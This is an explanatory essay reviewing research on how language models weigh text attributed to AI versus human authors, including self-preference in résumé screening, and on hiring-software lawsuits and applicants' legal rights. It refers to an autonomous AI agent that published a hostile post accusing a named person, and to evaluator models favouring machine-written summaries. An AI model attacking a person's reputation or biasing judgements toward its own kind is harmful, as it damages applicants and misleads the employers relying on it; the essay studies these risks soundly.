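Researchers can test whether models favor other AIs by keeping a text the same and changing only its stated author. In most such experiments, models trusted the text less when it was attributed to an AI, by amounts ranging from tiny to large. The main exception is an experiment that told the models they were AIs and that some of the other participants were AIs "like you".

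### Opinions on public issues

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral's large model. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no author named and once under each of nine labels. The labels attributed the statement to a person, a person from the US, France or China, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

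Compared with naming no author, attributing a statement to a language model lowered average agreement by 0.85 points out of 100 for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. Attributing it to "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for the first three models and raised it by 0.67 for o3-mini, so part of the change came from naming any author. Agreement was slightly lower with the AI label than with the person label for the first three models, and nearly the same for o3-mini. The changes are statistically significant, but with 4,800 statements rated under each label, even trivial differences can be significant.

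Nationality mattered much more. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale suggest that models judge a statement partly by whether it fits what they expect its author to believe. A model may have few expectations about an AI's views on vaccine mandates. It might have more about an AI's views on discrimination against AIs, but that wasn't one of the 24 topics.

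All the models except o3-mini agreed less with statements when the prompt named them as the author, with exceptions on some topics. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), by contrast, reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

One weakness of Germani and Spitale's test is that language models wrote all the statements when asked for "the right position" on each topic. Average agreement was already above 90% with no author named, so an AI label could raise it only slightly. A model would probably be less certain about an accusation against Dana Reyes, so a label could affect its judgment more.

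### Citing documents marked as human or AI

Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to what a search agent does. They gave a model a question and a set of search results, only one of which contained the answer, and asked it to answer and cite its sources. They used 1,000 questions from two collections and had Llama 3 reword each document to produce a machine-written version.

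The researchers marked each document "Human" or "LLM". In some runs the labels were true and in others they were swapped. This is how often GPT-4 cited the right document on one collection, when that document was machine-written and the rest were human-written:

| Labels | Right document cited |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| True (right document "LLM", the others "Human") | 64.6% |
| Swapped (right document "Human", the others "LLM") | 72.2% |

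Swapping the labels on the same documents made a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All three models tested, including small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, favoured documents labelled as human-written in both collections. The shifts ranged from about 3 to 18 points, depending on the model, the collection and the measure of citation quality. The bias remained both when people had written all the documents and when Llama 3 had reworded all of them, so differences between human and machine prose can't explain it.

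But when every document had the same label, the researchers found no consistent pattern. So an AI byline on the post about Reyes might count against it mainly when the agent can compare it with something a person wrote, such as her rebuttal.

The labels also had much less effect on the answers than on the citations. In the example above, GPT-4 answered 74.0% of questions correctly with the true labels and 74.2% with the swapped ones. It may have answered some questions from its training, or used documents without citing them. If a recruiter's agent used the post about Reyes without citing it, the post could influence the agent's verdict, and the recruiter would have no link to check.

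All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are much less capable than those in current search agents. The result is useful mainly because it shows that a single word about authorship can change how a model uses a document.

### A larger effect on judgements of style

Haverals and Martin, in *The human-authorship halo*, found a much stronger bias in 13 models they tested in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The models chose which version better matched the intended style, such as science fiction or Cockney dialect.

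Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version about half the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled as AI-written and 64.1% of the time when the labels were swapped, a difference of 34.3 points. Among 556 people who did the same task, the difference was 13.7 points (47.8% against 61.5%). All 13 models chose a text more often when it was labelled as human-written.

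The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so a famous author's reputation could have caused some of this. But the pattern was similar when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when they said "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and chose the AI's version 39.9% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and 65.7% of the time when it was labeled as human-written.

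The bias also affected judgments about a rule that anyone could check. One exercise was to write without the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when told an AI had written it, but in 23 of 36 when told a person had. Some of their responses included the false claim that it avoided the letter. People, by contrast, chose it less often when it was labelled as human-written. Language models are bad at counting letters, so this result may overstate how readily a label would override other facts.

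The models' explanations also changed with the labels. In the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of comparisons, and nearly always reversed at least one of the arguments for it. For example, models praised the translator's phonetic Cockney spelling as a sign of commitment when told a person had written it, but criticised it as caricature or nearly incomprehensible when told an AI had. If a recruiter asked an agent why it had dismissed the post about Reyes, it might cite a lack of detail even though the byline had made the difference.

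Judging literary style is very different from judging an accusation, though. Readers often value originality and effort in literature, and the author's identity can seem relevant to both. So the size of this effect is not a good estimate for hiring decisions, even if the direction is the same.

### When the model is told that it belongs to a group

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) provides the best evidence in the other direction. The researchers gave 12 openly downloadable models questions with one correct answer each, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the prompt gave no information about the participants, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time.

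In other versions, the prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled the seven participants as members of that group or of another one:

| Groups named in the prompt | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| "Group Blue" and "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |

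Models followed participants labelled as AI assistants significantly more often than unlabelled ones, which they followed 13.3% of the time. The rate for participants labelled as human wasn't significantly different from the unlabelled rate, perhaps because the models treated unlabelled participants as human. The higher rate for AI assistants is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a bias in favour of AIs.

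However, the models seem to have favoured whichever group the prompt put them in, rather than AIs in general. Labelling participants with a meaningless colour had almost as much effect as labelling them as AIs. When the prompt presented GPT models as the other group, models also followed them less often than they followed unlabelled participants, though a general trust in AIs should have had the opposite effect. An agent running on Claude might therefore treat MJ Rathbun as a member of its own group if it divided the participants into AIs and humans, but as an outsider if it divided them by company or model family.

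The effect also mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. They then followed the unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time, and labelling the participants as AIs made no significant difference. A search agent that reasons about its sources should therefore be less susceptible than one that answers directly.

Adding one participant who gave the right answer could make models more likely to follow a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other, models followed the majority 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% with no dissenter. These are averages across the three kinds of group, and the increase was smallest for AIs and humans. With reasoning, a dissenter from the other group no longer had this effect. If several AI agents accused Reyes and she alone denied it, her denial might conceivably make a model that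 answers without reasoning more likely to side with them.

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that models debating one another were far more likely to defer uncritically to another participant than to cling to their own answers. Removing the labels that showed who had said what reduced both tendencies. But the other participants were also models, so the models may have been deferring to anyone who disagreed, not to AIs in particular.

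Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested favouritism by dividing 64 agents into two groups and having them share points between pairs of recipients, where giving more to one meant giving less to the other. The agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents. When the prompt said that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared. The researchers think that models have learned to favour their own group from human writing, but have also learned a norm of treating people fairly that can override this habit.

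Neither experiment found a significant penalty for being human once a model was told the others were people. This matters for Shambaugh's fear that a chatbot would side with another AI, and would do so against a person.

### Why a label could cause distrust or favour

Models could have learned from people's writing to distrust AI authors. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025), 261 people judged writers before and after learning how much the writers had used AI. The disclosure generally made the writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially in social and personal writing. If people express this attitude online, the words "AI-generated" will often appear next to criticism in the text that models are trained on.

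Haverals and Martin suggest that later training adds to this. Developers reward models for giving answers that people prefer, which may teach the models to treat human judgement as the standard. No one has tested either explanation by training models that differ only in the suspected cause.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people trusted a research abstract more when told that a language model had helped write it, and a lack of disclosure often made them suspicious. A model could learn to trust AI writing in some kinds of text and distrust it in others. An accusation against a named person seems closer to the personal writing in Nakano and colleagues' study than to a research abstract.

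Some distrust would also be justified, because language models do invent facts. A note that an unsupervised agent wrote an accusation is a good reason to check it before repeating it, and an agent that gave the post about Reyes less weight for this reason wouldn't necessarily be biased. In Abolghasemi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the labels carried no information about which document held the answer, so a model that relied on them was making a mistake.

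A model could favour AI authors because of the role its prompt gives it. Human writing is full of people siding with their own group, and a model that reads "you are an AI assistant" and "these participants are AI assistants like you" may continue the pattern, even if it feels nothing for the other AIs. For this to happen, the text must indicate which group the model belongs to and make that group seem relevant.

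### What this means for the matplotlib post

In the post, MJ Rathbun supplied some of those cues by complaining, as an AI, of discrimination against AIs. A search agent reading it would find a dispute presented as one between AIs and humans. The agent couldn't learn from the post that it was itself an AI, but it might learn this from its own instructions.

Even so, the byline probably made the post slightly less convincing. In the experiment most like web search, models preferred documents marked as human, and in the experiment where models favoured AIs, reasoning largely removed that preference. If a search agent also read Shambaugh's reply, the contrast between an AI's account and a person's might help him further. This is a guess based on older models and different tasks, and the effect could be too small to change a verdict.

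The effect of framing the rejection as discrimination is harder to predict. Most of these experiments measured trust in facts or judgements of quality, and none tested whether models think rejecting an AI's work can be prejudice. If Germani and Spitale are right that models check whether an opinion fits its author, models might find the complaint more natural from an AI than from a person. But they might equally expect an AI assistant to have no grievances, and so find the complaint strange.

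Openly labelled posts like this one are also likely to be unusual. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an estimate that, among journal papers from early 2025, about 40 had statistical traces of AI writing for every one that disclosed it. The estimate doesn't cover blogs, but someone using an AI to attack a person has even less reason to disclose it than a researcher does. If AI labels mostly reduce trust, an attacker can avoid that loss of trust by leaving the label off.

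### An experiment on a job applicant

A better test of Shambaugh's fear would use an accusation and a hiring decision. Researchers could invent an applicant like Reyes and give a search agent a fixed set of pages about her, including her employment history and one hostile blog post. In every version, the post would claim that she rejected a code contribution from an AI agent and later submitted the same fix as her own. Three things would vary independently:

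| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Byline | None; a named person; an autonomous AI agent |
| Prose | Written by a person; reworded by a language model |
| Framing | No motive given; prejudice against newcomers; prejudice against AI |

This gives 18 versions of the post (3 × 2 × 3). The post would describe the contributor in the third person, so that either a person or an AI could plausibly have written it. People would need to check that the two prose versions make the same claims. The newcomer framing is included because any accusation of prejudice might hurt an applicant, whoever the supposed victim is.

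The main measure would be whether the agent recommends interviewing her. Asking the agent how much it trusts AI authors would be a poor substitute. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) measured models' stated trust separately from their simulated choices between human and algorithmic advice, and found their biases inconsistent. The researchers should also record whether the agent states the accusation as fact, attributes it to the blog, or leaves it out.

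If the agent sympathized with AI authors, it would produce more rejections under the AI byline than under the person's, whichever prose version it read. If this happened only when the post alleged prejudice against AI, the byline alone wouldn't be enough to cause it, and the post would also have to present the dispute as one between AIs and humans. Fewer rejections under the AI byline would indicate distrust. Trials without the hostile post would show how much harm the accusation does under any byline.

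The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose an agent rejects Reyes 20% of the time under a person's byline and 25% under an AI's. The researchers would need about 1,100 verdicts for each byline, or roughly 3,300 per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about six times as many to detect a five-point change in the byline's effect between the two prejudice framings. The verdicts should cover many invented applicants and accusations, because thousands of verdicts on one applicant would show only how models treat that case.

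They should also run each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with and without an instruction telling it that it is an AI assistant. Soffer and colleagues' results suggest that an AI byline is most likely to help the accuser when the model is told it is an AI and answers without reasoning.

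## Hiring software that judges applicants

No published study seems to have tested how hiring agents respond to a hostile blog post, but researchers have tested how language models judge applications that differ only in who or what wrote them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models choose between a person's summary of their own career and a machine's summary of the same career. The stronger models usually chose the machine's. Some of the figures were lower in the paper's June 2026 revision.

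### Rewriting 2,245 résumés

Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written on the site LiveCareer before chatbots were common. The résumés covered 24 occupations, including teacher, chef and engineer. The researchers removed each résumé's executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves, and had nine models write replacements based on the rest of the résumé. They asked for 30 to 80 words, close to the usual length of the originals, so that a model's summary wouldn't win just by being longer. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and all nine date from 2024 or earlier.

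Each model then compared its own summary with the person's or with another model's, shown in random order. Its instructions described it as a résumé screener and limited its answer to "A" or "B". It saw only the two summaries, because the rest of the résumé was the same for both.

This is a problem because a model writing from the full résumé can mention facts that the applicant's own summary left out. In an example from the appendix, one applicant's summary describes an outgoing attitude and a talent for resolving network issues. GPT-4o's version mentions a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in Twi, and work as a teacher and nursing aide. An evaluator that can't see the rest of the résumé has good reason to prefer the second summary, whoever wrote it.

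### Measuring the bias

The researchers' simplest measure compares how often a model chooses its own summaries with how often it chooses other people's or models':

bias = P(chosen | evaluator wrote it) − P(chosen | someone else wrote it)

The model has to choose one summary from each pair, so if it picks its own 91% of the time, it picks the other 9%, and its bias is 82% (91% − 9%).

That figure would also be high if the model's summaries were simply better. A second measure therefore looks only at the better summary in each pair:

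bias = P(chosen | better, evaluator wrote it) − P(chosen | better, someone else wrote it)

Suppose people prefer the machine's summary in 60 pairs and the applicant's in 40. If the model agrees with them on 57 of the 60 but only 10 of the 40, its bias is 70% (95% − 25%). A model that agreed with people equally often in both groups would score zero, even though people preferred the machine's summary more often.

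To find out which summaries were better, the researchers recruited 18 people online. Three people judged 30 pairs of summaries for each comparison. Unlike the models, they could open the full résumé. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise estimate. An earlier version of the paper estimated DeepSeek-V3's bias towards its own summaries over Llama's at 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from −22% to 39%.

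The researchers also used a regression on all 2,245 pairs. It adjusts for features of the writing, such as length, tone and long words, and for how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. It then gives a coefficient, β, for the effect of the evaluator's authorship, which converts to a bias:

bias = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, so the odds that it picks its own summary are e^β, or about ten to one, and the bias is 9/11, or 82%. However, none of the adjustments directly measures whether one summary mentions a qualification that the other leaves out.

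### Machine-drafted against human-drafted summaries

A further test in the appendix deals with that problem better. Instead of writing a new summary, each model revised the applicant's own, with instructions to keep every claim and add none. Converting the coefficients from both tests gives these biases over the applicant's version:

| Evaluator | Its own new summary | Its own revision of the applicant's summary |
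|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

The large drops for GPT-4o and Qwen suggest that extra facts explained much of their preference for the new summaries. The remaining bias is large, since a model with a bias of 49% picks its own revision about three times out of four. However, some revisions added claims. One applicant mentioned a "proven ability to establish rapport with clients", and a small Llama model expanded this into "cultivating long-term relationships that support business objectives".

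The six strongest models in the table have biases of 67% to 82% for new summaries. Xu and colleagues had given ranges of 68% to 92% in their October 2025 conference abstract and 68% to 88% in an earlier version of the full paper.

The paper calls this self-preference, but its comparisons between models point to something broader. These are the biases when three of the models compared their own summaries with one another's:

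| Evaluator | Other model | New summaries | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 12% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −18% | −21% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% (not significant) | −25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 2% (not significant) | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | −3% (not significant) | 33% |

GPT-4o preferred both rivals' revisions to its own. Every pair of models appears twice, once with each as the evaluator, so any general advantage of one model's writing cancels out in the average. The average self-preference is about 2% for new summaries and 4% for revisions, much smaller than the same three models' biases against human writing. The models therefore seem to have favored machine-drafted summaries in general, with little extra preference for their own, as Żatuchin also found for product descriptions. The researchers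 didn't include a direct test, in which each model would choose between an applicant's summary and one by a different model.

Two later papers suggest that drafting still affects how software judges applicants. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) describes this preference, in the rest of its title, as "independent of candidate quality". If some models' drafts do better with evaluators generally, an applicant's choice of chatbot could matter even when the employer uses a different model. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested résumé changes that shouldn't affect a candidate's competence. AI-polished prose and layout quirks were among the changes that made the models' judgements least stable.

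### Simulated shortlists

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists. In each of the 24 occupations, they ran 30 rounds in which a model chose four finalists from ten entries. Five candidates were each entered twice, once with their own summary and once with a summary written by that model. On average across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the machine-drafted entries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. (The introduction to an earlier version gave 15% to 68%.) At 60%, an average shortlist of four would have about 2.5 machine-drafted entries and 1.5 human-drafted ones. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in automobile and agriculture jobs.

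Part of the advantage exists because the other applicants don't have the same help. If all ten entries had used the evaluator's model, each would again have a 40% chance on average. The researchers worry that people without access to the right model would lose out, and that all applicants would gradually adopt that model's style.

The simulation may exaggerate what happens in a real hiring round. The models had to pick the candidates who best fit "the role", but the published prompt doesn't describe one, and they were again given only the summaries. With a job description and a full employment history, they would have more information than a paragraph of prose.

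### Two remedies

The researchers tried two ways of reducing the bias. First, they told the evaluator not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumés. Then they put the evaluator on a panel with the two smallest Llama models, which had little or no bias, and took a majority vote.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
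| Instruction to ignore authorship | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Panel of three models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The 2025 abstract reported that the bias fell by over 60%. In the revised paper, the panel cut it by 60% to 71%, but the instruction cut it by 62% for Llama, 26% for GPT-4o and 17% for DeepSeek-V3.

The panel's results are less impressive than they look. If the two small models had voted at random, they would have outvoted the main evaluator a quarter of the time. This would have halved the evaluator's bias, from 82% to 41% in GPT-4o's case, but also halved its advantage over chance in picking the better candidate. Before using such a panel, an employer would need to check that the panel can still recognise a good applicant.

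These results show that a model's assessment of a person can depend on who wrote the text about them. They don't show that models sympathize with other AIs, because the résumés had no authorship labels. The models read only text supplied by applicants, or by models writing on their behalf, and didn't search the web or see anything hostile. A blog post accusing Dana Reyes of taking credit for a colleague's work could affect hiring software only if the software, or the person using it, looked beyond her application.

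### Whether hiring tools read the open web

Much hiring software doesn't need to search the web. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes language models that extract information from résumés, identify the requirements in job descriptions and fill gaps in sparse applications. A tool that reads only these documents can't repeat claims from a blog post. It could still make its own errors, and the review warns that filling gaps could turn a model's plausible guesses into "false biographical evidence".

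A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, a Californian company, alleges that its widely used hiring platform does look further. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, from the nonprofit legal group Towards Justice, names job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik as plaintiffs. They filed it in a California state court on 20 January 2026.

Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that Eightfold's models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. The platform builds "talent profiles" that describe applicants' traits, such as teamwork or introversion, and predict their future jobs. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the plaintiffs say the platform then scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants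 before a person sees their applications.

Eightfold and the people suing it disagree about where its information comes from. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Eightfold compiles data scraped from online sources, including social media profiles. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* lists the alleged sources as applicants' résumés and profiles, publicly available professional information, employers' data and proprietary data sets. Eightfold spokesperson Kurt Foeller told Reuters that the company relies only on information from candidates and employers. "We do not scrape social media and the like," he said.

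If the plaintiffs are right, false information on the web could lower an applicant's score without the applicant or the employer knowing. But the allegations don't establish that Eightfold would pick up a post like the one about Reyes, because a system that collects professional profiles wouldn't necessarily collect what strangers have written about someone.

A recruiter could find the post without specialist software by asking ChatGPT about her, as Shambaugh imagined. There seems to be no reliable evidence on how many recruiters do this. Xu and colleagues cite a survey estimating that 70% of companies would use AI in hiring in 2025. The survey comes from ResumeBuilder, a commercial résumé site, and using AI in hiring could mean anything from writing job adverts to ranking applicants. A good study would need to ask recruiters what they type into chatbots and, ideally, check their search histories,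 because people may not admit to looking up applicants.

### Is Eightfold a reporting agency?

The lawsuit's main legal question is whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers Eightfold. This 1970 US law regulates companies, typically credit bureaus and background-check firms, that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. Jacobs describes the suit as the first in the US to accuse an AI hiring vendor of violating the act.

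TechTarget's article argues that Eightfold only supplies software, and points out that a company selling a database doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data there. This argument is good if Eightfold processes only what applicants and employers give it, but much weaker if Eightfold adds information about applicants from elsewhere. The legal question therefore depends partly on the disputed facts.

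The plaintiffs can no longer rely on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, that hiring scores were likely to count as consumer reports. Jacobs notes that the bureau withdrew the guidance under the Trump administration.

MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reported on 20 April that Eightfold had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law doesn't apply to software that analyses applicants' own information for an employer's internal use. By the end of April, Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) listed the case in federal court in Northern California. The request for dismissal is the latest reported step.

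### What an applicant could learn and contest in the US

Reyes would have to learn that the post had played a part in a rejection before she could object to it. If she were applying in the US and the Fair Credit Reporting Act covered the employer's tool, the employer would need her written permission before getting a report on her, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) notes that the company behind the report would also have to give applicants a practical way to dispute and correct information.

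Once she disputed the accusation, the company would normally have 30 days to investigate, and would have to correct or delete anything it couldn't verify. That would help her, because an anonymous agent's claim about who wrote some code is hard to verify. But the correction would apply only to that company's files, and the post would stay online for other employers to find.

The Act generally covers reports from outside companies, not an employer's own research, so a recruiter who asked a chatbot about Reyes would probably have none of these duties. The chatbot's developer probably wouldn't either, unless a court decided that it was in the business of supplying reports on people.

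Discrimination law can apply to hiring software too. In another case, applicants claim that the hiring platform Workday discriminated against older, disabled and Black people. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 a judge allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to continue. The judge accepted that the claims had a sufficient link to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. But this law covers discrimination based on characteristics such as age, disability and race, so it wouldn't protect Reyes from a rejection based on a blog post, or an applicant who lost out for writing their own résumé.

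### Rights in the UK and the EU

Since Reyes lives in Leeds, a British employer would have to follow the UK version of the GDPR, Europe's main data protection law. Article 15 lets her ask for the personal data an employer holds about her and any available information about where it came from. The employer normally has a month to reply. She could ask to see the chatbot's answer if the recruiter saved it, but if the recruiter just read it and closed the window, the employer may have nothing to send her.

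Under Article 14, an employer that gets information about an applicant from somewhere else should tell her without being asked, usually within a month. There are exceptions, and an applicant who hears nothing has little reason to suspect that the employer broke the rule.

Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected. How much this helps depends on the agent's wording. If the agent wrote "Reyes takes credit for others' work" in the employer's file, she can try to show that this is false. If it wrote "a blog post accuses Reyes of taking credit for others' work", the sentence is accurate even though the accusation is false. She could still ask the employer to add her side, or argue that it has no good reason to keep the sentence.

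Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The law's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a vendor's hiring score. The UK relaxed its rule in 2025 to allow more automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result and ask for human intervention. Neither rule would help Reyes much if a recruiter read the chatbot's answer and made the decision personally.

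The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, but the duties this places on employers don't apply yet. Employers will have to tell applicants when they use these systems and assign competent people to oversee them. The Act also gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. The employment duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so applicants will probably have to wait for that too.

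Reyes might also consider suing the chatbot's developer for defamation, but three prominent early cases in the US ended without a court awarding damages. In one, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and Walters hadn't shown any harm. In another, Microsoft's Bing confused Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name, and a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025, after he complained that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. If Reyes found out that a recruiter had believed the accusation and rejected her because of it, she would have better evidence of harm than Walters did.

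### When many employers use one model

The damage also depends on whether employers make the same mistake. Suppose Reyes applies for 20 jobs and has a 4.5% chance of losing each one because of the post. If the employers' decisions are independent, she has about a 60% chance of losing at least one job because of the post (1 − 0.955²⁰), but almost no chance of losing all 20. If every employer uses the same agent and it always gives the same result, she has a 4.5% chance of losing all 20 and a 95.5% chance of losing none.

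The average number of jobs lost is 0.9 in both cases, but sharing one agent concentrates the losses on a few people, who can't get past the error by applying elsewhere.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found a similar pattern in real decisions by software from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. The data included 42 models that each screened applicants for more than one employer. If one of these models rejected an applicant at one company, it also rejected them at any other company that used it. People would need to send 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to less than 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

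In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and did not find this pattern. The share of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics study also simulated what would have happened if every model had assessed every applicant. At least one model would have recommended each applicant, although many had received no recommendation for any job they had applied for.

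Using different language models helps only partly, because their judgements tend to agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms with the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms' choices had been unrelated, and 75% if all the firms had used one model that always gave the same ranking. Some applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the shared rejections were not necessarily all errors.

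*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that rejection by one firm needn't mean rejection by all, even when they share an algorithm. If firms take turns hiring the highest-ranked person still available, everyone else moves up the list after each hire. With the same number of jobs to fill, a shared ranking then leaves as many people without work as separate rankings would, although probably different people.

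This argument is strongest when firms have to fill their vacancies from the same pool. It is weaker for an accusation of misconduct, because an employer may prefer to leave a job empty or advertise it again. If an agent told every employer that Reyes steals credit, she might not move up anyone's list as other candidates found work.

Employers could also repeat the error without sharing a model, because agents from different companies can find the same blog post. AI search systems often return different pages and answers to the same question, which would work in her favour. But she would have to challenge each employer's records separately. If one employer corrected its file, the other 19 wouldn't know, and their agents could still find the post.
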